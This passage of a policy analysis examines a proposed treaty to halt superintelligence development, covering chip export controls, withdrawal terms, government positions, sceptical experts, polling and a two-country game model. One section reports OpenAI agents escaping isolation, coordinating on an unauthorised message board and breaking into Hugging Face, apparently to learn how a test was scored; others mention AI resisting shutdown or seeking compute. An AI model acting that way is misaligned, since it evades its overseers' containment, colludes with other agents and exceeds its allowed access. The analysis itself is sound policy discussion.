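The MIRI draft has an advantage over unregulated sabotage because inspectors could show that a suspicious site was harmless before anyone attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification eventually, and they see deterrence as a way to make governments accept it. But governments that feared sabotage might hide or fortify their data centres, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

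### Controlling chips and markets

Trade measures are a safer way to deal with most countries, because few can build advanced AI without imported hardware. MIRI proposes that members deny outsiders chips and the machines that make them. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would gradually lose its value. Members would also stop outsiders from using the coalition's chips remotely for forbidden work.

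A ban on importing AI services from countries outside the treaty would cut foreign companies' revenue and protect members' companies from less regulated competitors. Members could also offer their own AI services only to countries that keep their promises. A provider can cut off an online service as soon as a country breaks a promise, but chips the country already has would keep working. The threat of losing access gives no leverage over a country that can run a downloaded model on its own chips.

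Such controls can also cover computing power that companies use abroad. Chinese companies had been training models on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required exporters anywhere in the world to obtain an American licence before supplying advanced chips that they know a data centre will use to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users.

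The rule could hold back the largest Chinese projects, but its threshold for significant computing power is too high to enforce the MIRI draft's limits. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 758 H100s, which is 47 times the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. A Chinese company renting just under the rule's threshold could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days at full speed.

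The United States announced the rule as President Trump left on a trip that included meeting President Xi in China (The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A month earlier, it had protested when Washington ordered US civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

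Singapore responded by defending its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Experts told CNA that the restrictions could damage reputations and hold back AI in the region (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, 2026).

A treaty would need the cooperation of many of the countries that this rule has annoyed. The same controls could cause less resentment if they applied equally to American, Chinese and other companies, and if countries could avoid them by joining the treaty and accepting inspections. The present rule gives China no similar way to avoid the controls.

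### Leaving the treaty

The NPT lets a country leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The MIRI draft uses the same test but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the country would have to permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or move them to council-approved sites abroad. The NPT has no such requirement, so North Korea kept its reactor when it left. Under the MIRI draft, a country that had given up its chips would still face protective actions if it later tried to build superintelligence.

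A great power would probably refuse these terms. The United States would have to give up or destroy most of the world's AI computing power, nearly all of it private property, and might owe the owners enormous compensation. China would have a veto over where the hardware went. Even if both governments signed, neither could easily force the other to comply, because a country leaving to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips.

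The withdrawal terms would also penalize a country that left because another had cheated. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese project and withdrew, it would have to disable its own clusters while the Chinese project might still be running. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can instead suspend its own obligations after a serious breach that radically changes every party's position. The United States did something similar in February 2019, when it suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty over Russia's missile and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The MIRI draft should specify when suspension is allowed and who must confirm the breach. Otherwise, a government could invent a breach to avoid the withdrawal terms.

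Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. A permanent off switch would tempt hackers, and neither government is likely to trust its rival with one. Expiring licences seem more practical, though the technology is not ready.

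A great power might more readily accept a rule that kept the training limits and inspections in force for several years after it gave notice of withdrawal than one that disabled its chips. It would keep its property, and other countries would have time to respond, though they would have less protection than if the chips were disabled.

### When a state or province breaks the rules

Suppose a company in Texas starts a forbidden training run and the state government helps it keep inspectors out. The United States would be responsible under international law, even though the federal government might be trying to stop the run. The MIRI draft's procedure does not distinguish this from a secret federal project. Article XII covers a "State or other actor", so another country could claim a right to attack the site even if the federal government had never approved the work.

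An attack would be hard to justify as necessary while the national government was willing and able to act. Washington should have to tell the council at once, send in federal officials with the treaty's inspectors, and cut the site's power within a day. Other countries could meanwhile stop selling to the company and block its services. If Washington missed the deadline, whether by choice or because of a court order, the council should treat the breach as a national one and begin sanctions against the United States, although the draft's present rules would let Washington veto them.

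## What are the main political obstacles?

President Trump rejects any international scheme to control AI, and no major government has proposed a worldwide halt like the one in the MIRI draft. Many leaders called for stronger controls in the second half of 2026, but almost everything they agreed to is voluntary.

### Where governments stand

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump flatly rejected the idea of a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He would leave monitoring of the technology to the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed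 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Trump has since softened his tone a little. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

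Finland and Norway launched a declaration the day before Trump's UN speech. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, though it is often called a 22-country declaration. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries had joined by 25 September. The signatories ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain ability thresholds. Such an institution could one day run a treaty, but the signatories did not ask for a ban. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at the launch.

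France and Britain have their own initiatives. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. Their stated ambition is to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption" (text reproduced by the Dutch government in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, but if other governments wait in the same way, none will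 legislate.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked in November for a global framework within a year, but his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to meet that deadline. The UN's dialogue on AI meets again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that.

| Act in 2026 | Who has agreed | Legal force | Limit on AI's abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, led by China | Probably binding on countries that ratify it | None announced |
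| September declaration | 26 countries by 25 September, and the European Commission | None | No |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Voluntary | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | None | No |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | None | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | None | Not in the proposal |
| US licences for remote use of chips | The United States alone | Binding | Only indirectly, for Chinese companies |

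The laws that already bind AI companies, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, don't limit how capable a model may be.

### Distrust between Washington and Beijing

China has voiced more support for international rules than the United States has. President Xi Jinping has called for global AI governance since 2023. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials want to base in Shanghai (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026).

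A country that is behind in AI has a reason to ask for rules that would slow the leader, so China's diplomatic statements are weak evidence that it would accept a halt. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence, because the journal is written mainly for the party's own officials. But the essay's warning doesn't show that China would let American inspectors into its data centres. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI tells its donors that "Trump is the bottleneck". That may be true of starting talks, but nobody knows whether China would accept the terms.

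The two governments can agree on small things. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI was at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting in September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against either expecting a slowdown or ruling one out. No limit on AI training has followed.

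Meanwhile both countries are recruiting partners. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which supports AI growth and praises "entrepreneurship and innovation" for contributing to prosperity. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supplies, that same month and then signed the September declaration. So the two camps are not yet exclusive, and some governments evidently want both American technology and international oversight.

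Unequal computing power makes an agreement harder to reach. The United States has roughly five times as much as China, and Trump told the UN General Assembly that America is winning. A government that believes it is winning has more to lose from a halt. China could object that the treaty would lock in the American lead, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

### The Sanders bill and the Senate

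The most ambitious American proposal is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

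The ban would probably win more votes if it defined superintelligence more narrowly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than the name implies, which is far surpassing humans at essentially everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court could therefore decide that the bill bans a product people already use, in which case the new agency would have to supervise its destruction.

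Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), went to a committee in March. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Even if the new bill became law, it could not make a reluctant president negotiate seriously, and 34 senators could still block a treaty.

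Opinion on AI does not seem to follow party lines. Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and in 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep their AI laws. Possible 2028 presidential candidates are publishing AI plans. But a new president would not take office until January 2029, and Shane Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably exist before 2028.

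### What the companies stand to lose

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that went on data centres, whose value depends partly on demand for better models. The companies can also afford far more lobbying than treaty campaigners. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, for example, spends about $7,500 a month and has one full-time employee.

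But some people in the AI industry support controls. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic planned to ask the UN for oversight in the same week as Trump's speech. They told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). In July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A Google DeepMind engineer and an OpenAI safety researcher went further and endorsed the Sanders bill.

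A company can sincerely want a rule that it would never adopt alone, because a firm that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and staff. A treaty could solve that problem. But the same company may favour testing standards because it can meet them more cheaply than a small competitor can, so its support for testing is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on its next model.

AI companies' earlier promises are not encouraging. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. The office says none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The promises are also weak because each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are still good enough.

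### Experts who doubt the danger

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but LeCun thinks fears of extinction are nonsense. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people wrongly assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate. They said animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive and reproduce, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. LeCun has argued that language models understand too little of the physical world to become superintelligent. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling superintelligent ones.

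Treaty advocates reply that even without an instinct for power, an AI might resist being switched off or seek more computing power, because both would help it reach almost any goal. LeCun's point about ability has also become less convincing for work done on computers, though it is stronger for physical tasks. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

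Another objection, which does not depend on how clever AI becomes, is that society will have time to adapt to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that businesses and governments adopt even powerful inventions slowly. They favour stronger defences against accidents and misuse, and oppose restricting who can build AI, partly because that concentrates power. If they are right, a halt would give up large benefits for little safety. But slow adoption offers less protection if the danger begins inside an AI company, before the AI is sold.

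Governments can act without settling this argument, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, but they do need a rough view of the odds. In September, the UN panel warned of what Borenstein (2026) described in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* as a "slight but real potential" for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

### Countries that fear exclusion

Before the UN's first dialogue on AI in July, governments, companies, academics and campaigners sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. This is understandable when 2.2 billion people are still offline. A government with few data centres may see a limit on the largest models as a rule that lets rich countries keep what they have.

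Such countries are open to regulation in principle. President Lula of Brazil called for rules on AI and large technology companies just before Trump spoke. Kenya and South Africa signed the September declaration, which asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". A treaty that offered only restrictions would not meet that condition.

Mid-sized economies have a different fear. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), they can either adopt foreign AI and depend on whoever controls it, or limit its use and risk permanent economic and military decline. The memo recommends that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. President Emmanuel Macron proposed something similar at the UN, arguing that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and that countries should jointly develop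 an advanced open model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*).

A model of that kind would almost certainly need more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the MIRI draft would forbid it. France could then be left without an advanced model of its own, while American companies kept the ones they had already trained. But a halt would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, which pooled European computing might not achieve.

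### Public opinion

Americans consistently tell pollsters that they want AI controlled, but the results depend on the question. YouGov polled them in 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Gallup asked in 2025 about the trade-off between safety rules and speed, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The Future of Life Institute asked about proof of safety, and AP-NORC asked about the environment in a poll that Cappelletti cites.

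| Poll of Americans | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no, 21% unsure |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | Should anyone develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | 64% no |
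| AP-NORC, 2026 | How concerned are you about AI's environmental impact? | 53% extremely or very, up from 41% a year earlier |

The first three results suggest that a politician could support a ban without offending most voters. None measures support for a treaty that would let Chinese officials into American data centres, or for a halt that would lower the value of people's pensions. The 80% figure is not about superintelligence, since someone can want data rules and still want better chatbots. Opposition to local data centres may be the stronger political force because the centres affect people's electricity bills and neighbourhoods. But voters who object to noise and water use may be satisfied once a company builds somewhere else.

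Public opinion of AI also differs between countries. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. China's government does not face competitive elections, but it may still hesitate to stop something its people like.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in change any position?

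The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

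The incident changed what governments talked about. The September declaration mentions AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The UN panel published a special brief on the case and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The Security Council heard from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as well as Altman and Amodei.

It is harder to find a government that changed its mind. Sanders cited the incident when he announced his ban, but in March he had already wanted to stop data centre construction. At the UN dialogue in early July, the American delegation emphasised adoption and economic growth, and Trump took a similar position in September. American policy did change slightly. An executive order in June only asked companies to give the government voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before release, whereas the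 September accord added outside auditors. The break-in may have contributed to that change, as may the companies' own warnings.

The effect has been limited partly because people can draw opposite lessons from the same facts. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Sceptics see a badly secured experiment, which better isolation would fix. Treaty advocates see agents that broke the law to get something nobody had told them to seek, and they expect more capable agents to be harder to stop. Governments have mostly responded by proposing testing and incident reports, which both groups can support.

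### A two-country example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers helps to explain why fear alone may not produce a halt. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or halt. If only one races, it wins and gains 10, while the other loses 5. If both race, each gains 5, and if both halt, each gets 0. Whenever anyone races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both countries get −100 instead.

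If both race, each can expect 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 5 − 105*p*. This falls below zero, the value of a mutual halt, when *p* exceeds about 4.8%. A country that races alone can expect 10 − 110*p*, which falls below zero only when *p* exceeds about 9.1%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Halt while the other races | Both halt | Result without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
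| 2% | 7.8 | 2.9 | −6.9 | 0 | Both race and prefer it to a mutual halt |
| 6% | 3.4 | −1.3 | −10.7 | 0 | Both race, although a mutual halt would be better for both |
| 20% | −12 | −16 | −24 | 0 | Both halt if each trusts the other enough |

Between 4.8% and 9.1%, both countries would gain from a treaty, but each would gain more by cheating on it. Verification can remove that temptation. At 6%, a country that cheats successfully has an expected payoff of 3.4, but this falls to −1.3 if the other country discovers the cheating in time and starts racing too. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery exceeds about 72%, even with no other penalty.

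When the risk of catastrophe is above 9.1%, neither country wants to be the first to break a halt. But a country that expects the other to race will still race, even if the risk is 20%, because it faces the catastrophe either way and would rather not lose as well. It will halt only if it believes the chance of the other halting is greater than (1 − *p*)/10*p*, where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. That threshold is 90% when the risk is 10%, but only 40% when the risk is 20%. Governments therefore need less trust in each other if they are persuaded that the danger is greater, and better verification can lead them to halt at a lower perceived risk by making them more confident that the other will too.

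Persuading only one government of the danger achieves little. If Washington put the risk of disaster at 2% and Beijing put it at 20%, Washington would race, and Beijing would still race in response. Unequal computing power has a similar effect. Suppose that when both race, the leader gains 8 and the follower gains 2. The leader would then prefer a mutual halt only if the risk were above about 7.4%, but the follower would prefer one if it were above 2%.

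The thresholds depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If its harm is set at 1,000 instead of 100, they fall to about 0.5% and 1%, which is one reason people who expect extinction and people who expect a serious accident talk past each other. The example also assumes that one racing country is as dangerous as two. If one country's halting made a catastrophe less likely, perhaps by giving its rival more time for safety work, halting alone would look better than it does here.

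The two-country model leaves out third countries, the benefits of existing AI, and the possibility of building superintelligence safely later. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, though an American president, the Senate and the AI companies may each see different gains and risks. The two countries choose only once in the model, whereas a real halt would have to last year after year. If a halt had a 98% chance of lasting through any given year, it would have only about a 67% chance of lasting twenty years.
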